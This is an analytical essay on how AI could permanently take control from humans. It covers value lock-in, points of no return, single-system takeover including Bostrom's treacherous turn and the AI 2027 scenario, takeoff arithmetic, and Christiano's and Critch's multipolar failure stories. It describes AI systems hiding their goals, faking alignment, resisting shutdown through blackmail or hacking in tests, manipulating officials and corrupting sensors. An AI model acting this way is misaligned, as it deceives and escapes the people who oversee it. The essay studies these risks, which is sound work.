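Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, would make it possible to remove all these causes. They say much less about whether anybody would use it to do so.

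Of the obstacles to permanent rule, death is the easiest to overcome. An AI system does not age, and its owner can store copies in many places so that no accident destroys them all. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training a very close imitation of it, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies.

Those copies would also make revolt much harder. A regime that ran on loyal AI would have no soldiers who might refuse to fire and no workers who might strike. It could even assign each person an AI watcher. In 2022, chips with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, and Finnveden and colleagues expect the price to fall a lot. MacAskill thinks a regime able to design its citizens might not need to watch them, since it could make people who would never want to rebel.

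A world government would have no foreign rivals, and neither would a state so far ahead that nobody could challenge it. MacAskill adds that several powers could each last indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack. New technology would stop disrupting the political order once there was little left to invent.

Drift in the AI systems' own values is the hardest cause to remove, because an AI system has to learn about a changing world, and learning could change what it wants. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits and ways of thinking, and an AI system's might be too. Copying errors are easier to prevent. If a computer stores three copies of a file, each with an independent one in a thousand chance of an error at a given point, the majority will be wrong there only about three times in a million. With five copies, it will be wrong about once in a hundred million.

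Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. The institution could regularly reset its systems to an earlier, tested state. It could keep the original version in storage and start a fresh copy whenever a hard case came up, which MacAskill compares to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Many copies with slightly different experiences could vote, so that random drift in one would not matter. If some argument reliably changed the systems' minds, the institution could keep it away from them. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophy and technological progress.

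They are confident that such an institution could preserve information and defend itself, but less confident that its builders could align the AI systems and prevent drift. Aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. However, the argument about defence assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, and therefore no outside rivals, and gaining that dominance could be the hardest part.

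### Objections and replies

Even people who consider lock-in important have admitted that the early case for it was thin. Holden Karnofsky, who argued that this could be the most important century in history, listed lock-in among the weakest points of his series. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* came out two years later.

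The economist Robin Hanson (2022) was not persuaded that immortal AI would mean fixed values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, but their values change a good deal. He adds that software is immortal too, yet "it consistently rots". Hanson also argues that immortality is not enough to let anyone take over the world. In his view, the only scenario MacAskill describes that could lead to a takeover is one where a single AI improves extremely fast, which Hanson doubts will happen.

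The precautions above answer part of this objection. Firms change because they replace their people, and software tends to rot because the systems around it change. An institution that could reset its staff and keep its surroundings fixed would avoid both problems, though it would make less progress. Hanson's doubt about takeover is harder to dismiss. Finnveden and colleagues reply only that a large majority of the world's powers could set up a lasting institution by agreement, without predicting that they will.

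More basically, Hanson's objection is only to the claim that one set of values could last forever, and people could lose control permanently without that. Value lock-in is one way to lose control permanently, and a particularly thorough one. But AI systems might also change their values every decade, fight wars and replace one order with another, and still never return power to humans. Horses did not regain their place in transport when car companies went bankrupt. If humans are too weak to benefit from any of these upheavals, they have no chance of recovering control.

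Hanson also says that "forever" is the wrong word, since even a power that ruled Earth would meet competing aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues accept that aliens could end a lock-in. This possibility matters when estimating total value over trillions of years, but it is little comfort to humans, who would have to wait about 200,000 times the length of recorded history for aliens that might have no interest in helping them.

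Hanson's last objection is to MacAskill's remedy, which was to have institutions strong enough to limit competition between cultures while people worked out which values were best. Hanson fears that any authority with that much power could itself freeze the world's values. MacAskill's book acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in, but Hanson thinks MacAskill underrates the danger. Hanson is right that the remedy could cause the problem it is meant to prevent, since it requires an authority that can stop others from locking in their values but cannot lock in its own.

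In a 2025 essay, MacAskill responds to the broader doubt that history has always been in flux and will presumably stay that way. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always comes to rest, though this shows only that flux can end. His better argument is that people failed to control the future because they died, could not choose their successors' values and could not build institutions that stayed loyal to them, and that AI might change all three. He still expects this century to remove only about a third of the variance in how valuable the future might be.

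### The point of no return

The point of no return is the last moment when humans could still keep or restore control. It can come years before anybody notices harm. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) gives three examples.

- A developer has a superhuman AI agent that is still confined to its computers. Nobody knows how to align it, and rivals will soon build and release their own. There is no time to convince them of the danger.
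- Weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition makes it impossible to slow development or keep them out of positions of power.
- AI persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that no government or AI company will take a warning seriously.

In all three cases, life might look fairly normal, and no AI system is giving anyone orders. Kokotajlo quotes Ord's advice to focus on the "time of action", when people can still do something, instead of when the disaster happens.

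The date of the point of no return depends on whose actions count and what they could do. When a dam begins to crack, the last chance to repair it may be on Monday, while the valley can still be evacuated until Thursday. Kokotajlo is mainly concerned with the people trying to reduce AI risk, who could lose their influence while governments still had the power to act. In his second example, governments could shut the systems down but won't, because too many people profit from them. This is a serious setback for people trying to reduce the risk, but humanity has reached the point of no return only if the political situation can no longer change.

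After a takeover, people might still have a reasonable chance of recovering control for decades, until some later development removed it. In the Asterisk interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes one possible development of this kind, which is AI becoming self-sufficient. AI would reach this point when it could run and keep expanding the mines, factories and power plants it depends on without any human labour. Before then, AI systems that lost human cooperation would eventually run out of chips and electricity. Afterwards, people could no longer bargain by withholding their labour, though they might still have weapons or AI systems on their side.

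Humanity could also lose the chance to recover without anyone defending the new order. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that lose their ability to plan ahead as urgent events crowd out long-term work and the people who are good at it leave. The paper argues that once human capacity falls below some threshold, no rational institution would restore it, because that would mean paying people to relearn work that AI already does better. This claim is too strong, since states often keep expensive abilities in reserve, such as domestic farming and armies that they hope never to use. But they do so because they remember or can imagine needing them. A generation that had never seen people govern without AI might not think human government worth keeping in reserve.

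## One dominant AI system

In the best-known scenario, a single AI system becomes far more capable than anything else, overcomes all opposition and decides alone how civilisation develops. Most discussions of it rely on two terms that Bostrom introduced, singleton and decisive strategic advantage.

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. According to Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, that agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a machine, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced on each other. A superintelligent machine might run the world so discreetly that its inhabitants hardly noticed. Humans lose control of their future under only some of these arrangements.

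A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to achieve what Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls "complete world domination". The holder might be too cautious or too ethical to use it. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) proposes a lower threshold, a major strategic advantage, which is enough to threaten human society with catastrophe. An AI system that killed hundreds of millions of people and then lost would have had a major advantage but not a decisive one.

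### The sudden version

Later writers nicknamed Bostrom's most famous scenario "brain in a box". A research team develops a promising system on computers cut off from the outside world. The system becomes good at AI research, improves its own design and soon surpasses people at everything, while the rest of the world still looks much as it does today. By the time it gets out or the team releases it, nobody can stop it.

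Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares tell a more modern version in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In their story, a company leaves a new model working overnight on hard mathematical problems, and the model starts planning its escape. They offer this as one illustration among many, because they think the result is much easier to predict than how it will come about. Similarly, someone playing chess against a top program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them.

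The chess comparison is fair about skill, but chess players start with the same pieces. A top program will lose to a competent amateur if it starts with only a king and a pawn, and an AI system on a sealed computer starts at a similar disadvantage. The argument for a takeover by one system therefore has to explain how the system would gain the resources it lacks. The argument has five premises.

1. One system becomes far more capable than its rivals before they can catch up.
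2. Its capability gives it power over the physical world, including factories, weapons and people.
3. It is misaligned.
4. It hides its goals until resistance is futile.
5. Nobody can later reverse the result.

### Whether AI can speed up its own improvement

An intelligence explosion would be the simplest way for one system to get far ahead. The feedback loop that Good described can speed up or die out, depending on how quickly the research gets harder.

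Suppose AI systems do all the research, so doubling their capability doubles the research effort. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, twice the effort will finish it in three-quarters of the time. A doubling that took four months would be followed by one that took three, then one that took two and a quarter, and the total would be

4 + 3 + 2.25 + … = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 16 months

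By this arithmetic, capability would become infinite after 16 months, but in practice something such as chips, electricity or time for experiments would run short first. If each doubling instead took three times as much work as the last, the doublings would take four months, then six, then nine, and there would be no explosion. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for fully automated AI research.

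In his 2023 talk *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson guessed that software had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years. By software he meant everything except computing power, including better algorithms and data. He thought software might improve perhaps ten times as fast once AI could fully automate AI research, unless bottlenecks such as diminishing returns prevented it. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) reports a common answer to the worry about bottlenecks, which is that AI could also design better chips and speed up their production. That helps over a decade, but much less in an intelligence explosion that is supposed to take months, because chip factories take years to build.

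AI progress has sped up. The testing organisation METR measures it by the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. Amadori and colleagues cite METR's earlier finding that this horizon doubled every seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although a correction two months later lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have since reported doubling times of about four months.

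Faster progress does not prove there is a feedback loop, since companies were also buying far more chips. METR also said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had already reached that length. An explosion that began in the summer of 2026 might therefore not show up on METR's chart.

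Anthropic tries to measure the loop with its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its own model, Claude, "leads". In September 2026 Anthropic reported 26% for August, up from under 1% in February. This is a very fast rise, but Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and Claude does the work under human supervision. The index also doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The loop seems to have started, but it could not yet run without people.

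### What a lead is worth

An explosion would not by itself produce a single winner, because rivals might go through the same explosion slightly later. If capability doubles at a steady rate, the leader's advantage over a rival on the same path is

advantage = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If capability doubles every four months, a six-month lead makes the leader about 2.8 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 64 times as capable.

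The jump from 2.8 to 64 depends on the lead staying at six months while progress speeds up, and the lead often would not. Suppose every company's capability doubles every four months until the leader builds an AI researcher that makes the leader's capability double every month. The leader's advantage then depends on when its rivals get an equally good AI researcher.

| When rivals get the AI researcher | Leader's eventual advantage | Lead in time |
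|---|---|---|
| Six months after the leader | 64 times | 6 months |
| Three months after the leader | about 13 times | just under 4 months |
| At the same time as the leader | 2.8 times | 6 weeks |

If the leader sells access to its AI researcher as soon as it is ready, it ends up in the bottom row. If a rival steals each new model a month after the leader finishes it, the leader's advantage never grows beyond twofold. These figures are only illustrative because capability has no agreed unit, and a system that can handle tasks 64 times as long may not be 64 times as good at winning a war.

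In 2019, Kokotajlo mistakenly argued that one project could still win if AI developed gradually. He assumed a slow take-off, in which AI resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times as fast. During the Industrial Revolution, he argued, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. For example, the best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If history runs 10 to 100 times as fast, the necessary lead shrinks to between three years and about four months. Companies often have leads of that size, and Kokotajlo thought the leader could keep one for a few years by hoarding its discoveries.

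In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he withdrew the last step. If every project relies on its own discoveries, the leader stays the same amount of time ahead as progress accelerates. Similarly, if two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the acceleration came from a wind that pushed both cars equally, the distance would grow only slightly, and the time gap would soon be much less than three seconds. Public research and widely sold AI tools act like the wind. A company that produces only a small part of the world's progress would therefore find it about as hard to keep a three-year lead throughout a slow take-off as to turn a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

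Kokotajlo still thought a single company might get a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically important research when the take-off began. He also pointed out that small groups often gain control of large ones, so a company could take over the US government through lobbying and activism instead of war, possibly after its own AI systems had taken over the company. He admitted that his corrected model did not fit well with history, in which sudden changes in the balance of power have been fairly common.

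Part of the answer may be that technology does not speed up everything equally. AI will probably speed up research more than treaties, arms purchases or the recruitment of spies, which would give the leader more time to use its advantage. If AI made everything go 100 times as fast, including rival laboratories, spies, armies and parliaments, a one-year lead would be as hard to get as a 100-year lead is now, and winning would be no easier than before. Kokotajlo agrees that the uneven speedup matters but is unsure whether it outweighs the effect of a shorter lead.

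Leaks make it less likely that one system will dominate. In an interview on the EA Forum, Kokotajlo says security experts at the major AI laboratories assume that Chinese spies have already infiltrated them. Theft may also help a rival more than it did in the past. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project passed on the design of the atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union still needed four more years to build one, partly because it had to produce the plutonium. A rival with enough chips can run a stolen AI model immediately.

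Public results also look more like a close race than the beginning of a monopoly. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay, predicted that open models, whose weights anyone can download, would fade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) calls this the essay's clearest miss. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, scored Anthropic and OpenAI equally at 53 points in *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* in early September 2026. A new Anthropic model reached 58 later that month, while the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its best open model. Differences in points do not convert neatly into months of lead, and a company could have something much better that it has not released.

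### From capability to power

*Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), an online discussion, considers how a project with a very large lead in AI might turn it into control of the world. Christiano estimated there that a team with a budget of $1 billion that became 10,000 times as productive would produce about $10 trillion a year, still a modest fraction of world output. A 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. Christiano also expected AI to be better suited to production than to war, at least at first. If a company became rich enough to frighten governments, they would be more likely to confiscate its property than it would be to seize theirs.

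This calculation is less reassuring now, because the leading AI companies spend far more than $1 billion a year. A company that spends $50 billion would need only a 200-fold gain to reach the same $10 trillion. Christiano also allowed that what counts as wealth could change suddenly. If AI research quickly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company's share of the world's resources might jump from 0.01% to 90%. He thought this unlikely unless the change took almost everyone by surprise.

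One participant in Grace's discussion replied that conquerors do not always need many resources. Cortés and Pizarro each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Others objected that European diseases had helped, and that many local people who resented their rulers had joined the Spanish. Kokotajlo, who joined the discussion years later, answered that an AI system would find allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between groups of humans, one of them following the AI's advice.

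This is a good answer because it explains how a system with no body could get an army. But the AI would depend on those allies until machines could run the economy without people, and allies can change their minds. Even a combatant with a unique weapon may not be able to conquer everyone. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and participants in Grace's discussion disagreed about whether it could have used them to rule the world. The Soviet Union had already survived losing a large part of its territory and industry to Germany, and one participant expected that it would have responded to such an attempt by overrunning the rest of Europe. Another thought that the US government would never have accepted an even chance of its own destruction, whereas an AI system with a vast enough goal might accept that risk.

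AI might also invent weapons that give their owner a decisive advantage. Amadori and colleagues list several proposed examples, including drone swarms, cyberattacks that prevent an enemy from retaliating and defences that make nuclear weapons useless. But an attack using them would have to work almost perfectly the first time. If it missed a few nuclear submarines, they could destroy the attacker's own data centres and power stations.

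An AI system could do terrible damage even if its attempt to take over failed. In 1920 Hitler was a propagandist for a tiny party and controlled almost none of the world's wealth. Within 25 years he had started a war that killed tens of millions. He had a major strategic advantage in Sotala's sense, but he lost. Humans would keep control of their future after a failed AI takeover if the survivors could rebuild, so the difference between the two kinds of advantage matters here.

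### Hiding until it is strong enough

A dominant AI system might do what its owners want, in which case the danger comes from the owners. Some people expect the first superintelligence to give its makers world power, and others expect it to cause human extinction. Amadori and colleagues find that the two groups have similar views about the speed of progress and the power of the resulting systems, and disagree mainly about whether anyone will be able to control them.

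Modern AI understands instructions well, but this does not show that a dominant system would be aligned. A system clever enough to conquer the world would know that its developers did not want this, but it might not share their wishes, just as a con artist may understand his victims better than their friends do and still cheat them.

A more practical reason for doubt is that developers test their systems and correct what goes wrong. Bostrom's reply is the treacherous turn, which he describes in a passage of *Superintelligence* reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He imagines decades in which driverless cars and military robots cause occasional accidents but become safer as they become more intelligent. People reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer. A team then builds a system with general intelligence, tests it carefully and finds that it also behaves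 better as it gets smarter. The system behaves well because that is the best way to achieve its goals while it is weak, and it attacks without warning once it is strong enough.

An AI system could turn against people without having planned to from the beginning. Bostrom describes a system whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful, so it answers questions and makes money. Later it becomes clever enough to realise that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. It may then hide this idea until nobody can stop it.

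This scenario's weak point is its assumption that the system can hide its goals from the first day it has a reason to. Abilities usually develop gradually, so a system's early attempts at deception will probably be poor. Amadori and colleagues mention some evidence of this, from tests by Anthropic and by Palisade Research in which models resorted to hacking or blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The researchers noticed, and the models were not capable enough to succeed outside the test.

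Such warnings help only if developers draw the right lesson from them. Developers can penalise only the deception they detect, so training a model not to deceive may make it honest or teach it to deceive in ways they miss. In either case, developers would see fewer incidents. This makes the treacherous turn hard to rule out, but good behaviour is not evidence for it either. Someone who expects a turn needs other evidence, such as a model acting differently when it believes nobody is watching.

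Sotala gives another reason to expect early warnings. A system may have to act before it is sure of winning, because its developers might replace it next month or a rival system might take over first. If waiting means certain failure, even a 2% chance of success could be worth taking. The system might also want much less than control of the world, such as enough independence to protect itself from stronger systems. Most such attempts would fail and alert people to the danger, although some could be disasters in themselves.

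Bostrom describes a more patient AI system. If it expected its successor to have much the same goal, it might accept its own shutdown. It might even malfunction on purpose to convince its engineers that they had learned something important and could trust the next model. This would take remarkable foresight from a system still too weak to resist its developers, and the plan would fail if the engineers gave the next model a different goal. This scenario is possible, but much less likely than an ordinary botched escape.

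### Whether anyone could reverse the result

Outside rivals helped bring down many past regimes, but Bostrom points out that a bad singleton would have none. He thinks it might last forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenge.

Technology could also help the opposition. Bostrom mentions that cryptography might make some highly centralised singletons harder to establish. But ordinary people could use secret messages against an AI ruler only if they still had some means of acting on them. A split inside the system would be a more serious threat to its rule. A world-spanning AI would probably run as millions of copies, which might develop different goals unless the system used precautions like those in Finnveden and colleagues' account of lock-in. Even then, humans would regain control only if a faction needed their help or cared what happened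 to them.

### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025), which Kokotajlo wrote with four co-authors, is the most detailed recent version of the scenario. It describes an imaginary American company called OpenBrain month by month and has two endings. In one, people slow AI development in time. The other, called the race ending, shows how a system might get most of its power from people who think they are in charge, without a sudden escape from a sealed box.

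In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has AI systems by early 2027 that are better at AI research than any human, and it runs hundreds of thousands of copies of them at high speed. The staff can no longer follow how the systems think. Buteau recounts in *AI 2027 is a scenario not a prediction* that the systems come to seek resources and self-preservation, and pretend to be aligned to avoid being shut down. When evidence of the deception emerges, OpenBrain and the US government carry on because they fear that China will win. A later model, Agent-5, advises senior officials while manipulating the political system around them, and it arranges a sham peace treaty with its Chinese counterpart. It moves against humanity only when the economy can run without people. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, this could happen as early as 2030.

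Governments and companies give Agent-5 access to whatever it needs, so it does not have to conquer anything from inside a computer. This makes the step from capability to power much easier to believe than in the sudden version. But the scenario requires many people to make the same mistake repeatedly. Officials have to see evidence that the system deceives its makers and still keep putting it in charge of more. This is not far-fetched, since fear of a rival has led governments to make reckless decisions before. Still, the race ending depends on politics as much as on technology, and a single public scandal at the right time could change the outcome.

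*Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median estimate for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. The team kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, an event that the scenario places two years after publication would take about three years.

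The grade is useful, but it is weak evidence about whether the explosion will happen, because it covers predictions for 2025, before AI was supposed to speed up research very much. The team is also unsure how much AI helped researchers that year. AI Futures Project (2026) explains that its original estimate for early 2025 was too high because a METR study had not yet come out. It thinks that by late 2025 AI was helping about as much as the scenario had assumed for the start of the year.

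The scenario's estimate of OpenBrain's lead over its American rivals may prove less accurate than its dates. Several companies were close to the front at the start of 2026, and AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) revises the story to reflect this. Two competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, enter 2027 only one month behind OpenBrain. A one-month lead makes a system about 19% more capable if capability doubles every four months, and twice as capable if it doubles every month. OpenBrain's system would probably need a much larger advantage to overpower the other two.

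## Many misaligned AI systems

Humans could end up powerless even if several AI systems of roughly equal strength kept any one of them from ruling the world. In these scenarios, companies and governments deploy a great many AI systems throughout the economy, and most of these are misaligned. Like Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, the systems get their factories, bank accounts and drones from people. Such scenarios therefore need an explanation of why people would carry on for years while things went wrong, and why systems with different owners would not keep one another in check.

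The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch wrote the best-known versions of this scenario between 2019 and 2021. Their stories differ mainly in how far the systems' goals are from what people want.

### Proxy goals

The first of the two stories in Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but this method won't tell them whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it would make people much better at persuading Bob and only slightly better at working out whether his vote would help create that society.

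Companies and governments give their AI systems proxy goals. A police system built to reduce reported crime may begin by catching more criminals, but later it finds that discouraging complaints and hiding its failures works better. Corporate systems make profits at first by serving customers, and eventually by manipulating them and capturing regulators. Shareholders grow richer on paper, but when they try to use the money to change something, their AI advisers merely convince them that they have succeeded.

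For a while, people notice and fix these problems by choosing better measures or banning the worst abuses. As the systems become more complex, people need AI to design the fixes too, and they have to judge that AI by some measurable result. By then, millions of systems pursuing simple goals resist any serious reform.

Competition keeps countries from backing out, since a state that slowed down would soon fall behind economically and militarily. The early accidents look like familiar scandals, and people are getting richer, so well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. There may be no recognisable point of no return. In this scenario, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", humans survive, but their values become one rather weak influence among many on where civilisation goes.

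The story is most convincing where people can't check the results for themselves. People know when their house has been burgled, whatever the crime figures show, but they can't inspect their pension fund or a foreign army. Carl Shulman, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, criticized Christiano's gentle wording for hiding the role of force. If people eventually united against the systems, the outcome would depend on who controlled the armies, and by then the armies that mattered would be automated. People would be helpless because they would lose a war against the systems, whether or not one took place.

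### Systems that make the world look good

In 2021 Christiano described another scenario, in which society is much more careful. AI systems run factories, invest money and design weapons, and soon nobody understands the details well enough to judge a factory plan or an investment on its merits. People judge the systems by results instead, and they see their accounts growing and their cities surviving in war games.

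Several early accidents show the weakness of this approach. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter when it had no revenue. In one war game, the drones defending a city corrupt communications to hide that they have let the enemy take it.

People respond sensibly to each of these. They penalise a system whenever they discover a fraud, even much later. They audit the auditors and install a hundred cameras where there used to be one. The systems learn to avoid anything that people might eventually discover, and for a long time this means doing the job properly.

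But the systems have still learned to care about what the sensors record, and machines build more and more of the sensors. Human inspectors who take a factory apart find huge numbers of components whose purpose they can't work out. They can ask an AI auditor, but an ordinary one always reports that all is well, and one trained to be suspicious always reports a danger that it can't explain. Neither answer helps them, because each would be the same whether or not the factory was making weapons. Finally the systems break into the sensors, seize the data centres and give themselves perfect readings for ever, killing or confining anyone who might interfere.

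Having so many systems makes this harder to prevent. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agrees with an audience member that people would have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there were fewer of them and more human work went into each. Competition discourages this. At one stage in the story, people could still shut everything down and find out what the factories are for, but no country can do this alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. The point of no return comes when people can no longer invent better sensors, some time before the sensors fail.

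Christiano thought the story was too pessimistic in some ways. He expected alignment to be somewhat easier than it is in the story, and he thought AI systems might help people solve it during those years. He also thought it rather unlikely that every system would learn the goal its training rewarded, with none learning a stranger one. But he doubted that a real society would be this competent. I would add that a society able to build all these safeguards might also be able to agree on a pause, which the story rules out mainly by assuming that the rival powers cannot strike a deal.

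### The Production Web

The systems in Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) have cruder goals and don't even try to win human approval. In the first version of his story, technology companies sell software that analyzes a firm's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff without them, and it soon replaces managers, including some chief executives, in nearly every industry. Firms that hold back from using it lose business to faster rivals.

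The most automated firms trade more and more with each other. Together they can mine materials, build factories and generate electricity, so eventually they need nothing from anyone else. Critch calls this network the production web. Its last human workers leave with generous retirement packages. Each firm's goal is roughly to maximise production in its industry, and goods become very cheap.

Hardly any early accidents happen in the ordinary sense. The warning signs are that regulators lose track of the firms' transactions, and that board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Nobody can win an antitrust lawsuit, because that requires showing that consumers are worse off, and consumers are getting bargains. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, it is too late to reverse it, because the factories are well defended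 and people depend on them for their basic needs. The firms no longer have any reason to please people, and they gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans die out.

Critch then changes the details, but humans die out in every variant. In one, AI replaces the engineers before it replaces the managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the firms, and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries attract the firms by relaxing their rules, and their economies boom. The stricter countries give way or lose importance. Governments could now stop the web only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them.

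### The Flash Economy

The Flash Economy is Critch's fast version, and it gets out of control in little more than a year. A company releases free software for building autonomous organisations, which are programs that look for business opportunities, negotiate deals by email and take a commission in digital currency. Dozens of them exist by day 60. They spend their earnings on learning to bargain better, and by day 90 many can predict very reliably how human institutions will react. Some run anonymous news sites that publish true but carefully selected information to make companies more willing to deal with them.

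By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. Governments are slow to respond because, unlike a pandemic, the changes seem to be good news. One organisation builds free houses, at first 10,000 a day, and gives cars and yachts to homeowners who might otherwise complain about falling house prices. At the start of the second year, another organisation gets every nuclear power to disarm, after armed drones approach some of the leaders. This is probably the point of no return, although most people celebrate it. Three organisations then cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. To avoid war, they divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors. Humans die of the same shortages as in the slower story.

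Critch takes no position on how fast this could really happen, and his timetable is hard to believe. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day. If none shut down, one factory would become six after a day and about 60 million after ten days. But the division of the Earth does not depend on this speed, and it shows how rival AI systems could make peace with each other and leave humans out of the agreement.

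### Does the process matter more than any one agent?

Critch wrote so many variants to show that competition of this kind is what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result regardless of who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one member. Similarly, aligning or closing down a single company might achieve little, because another would take its place.

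Critch makes a similar point about war. In his example, two countries each build an AI system to detect attacks, and each promises total retaliation. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Putting people in charge of the response doesn't help if they have orders to retaliate and the system's warning is false. Better detectors would make the accident less likely, and so would a relationship in which neither country relied on threats of annihilation. He thinks both kinds of remedy are valuable and that technical researchers have neglected the second.

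Christiano replied that the machines in these stories are misaligned in the ordinary way. A company whose AI system was aligned with its shareholders could automate everything, produce as much as its rivals and still hand over the proceeds when the shareholders asked. Competition explains why firms produce so much, but not why people stop receiving any of the output. For that to happen, somebody must have built systems that value production for its own sake.

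He also argued that looking after people would cost too little to lose the race. Suppose that most owners reinvest 99% of their income, while one group reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human safety and comfort. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, then by the time the others have grown 10,000 times richer, the group's wealth relative to theirs has changed by a factor of

10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

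Christiano estimated a fall of roughly half, but on these assumptions the fall is closer to a third. The group remains rich and powerful in either case.

Critch accepted that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years, when small advantages might decide who survived. He imagined a board that meets its automated chief executive regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to stop consulting them, although every board wishes that all the others would keep their meetings. Critch also treated alignment as a matter of degree. If each of a million successive decisions preserved 99.99% of what people cared about and the losses compounded, the fraction left would be 0.9999^1,000,000, or effectively zero.

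Christiano answered that a system that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting from what the board really wants is a perfect example of misalignment. The dispute is partly about what "misalignment" means, but it also matters in practice. Christiano thought the easiest remedy was to build better systems, while Critch expected more from agreements that would let everyone slow down.

Christiano is right about Critch's original stories, since no shareholder wants a company that maximises production after the shareholders are dead. But the example of the board is harder to dismiss. Human supervision takes time as well as money, and a firm that needs a day to approve a deal may lose every deal to one that approves them in a second. The savings calculation doesn't cover this competition on speed. However, small losses need not multiply as Critch assumes in his arithmetic, because people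 can correct them as long as somebody is still checking.

Shulman thought governments would step in. By his 2021 figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together accounted for over $54 trillion of a world economy of more than $130 trillion. They routinely regulate companies for much weaker reasons than imminent extinction. If honest AI advisers warned their leaders that the present course would kill everybody, including them, only a handful of parties would have to agree. Critch still put the chance of extinction through such a race at 10% or more, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by one system. Shulman's argument is good if the advisers are honest, but leaders with misaligned advisers may never hear the warning, so his argument mostly supports Christiano's view that alignment comes first.

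### Influence-seeking systems

In the second story of *What failure looks like*, the systems' goals may have nothing to do with their tasks. A system that sought influence and understood its situation would still score well in training, because people give more responsibility to systems that perform well. If developers try to favour systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to get influence.

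Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce such systems. He was worried because a wide variety of goals could lead a system to seek influence, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. He was partly reassured because training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

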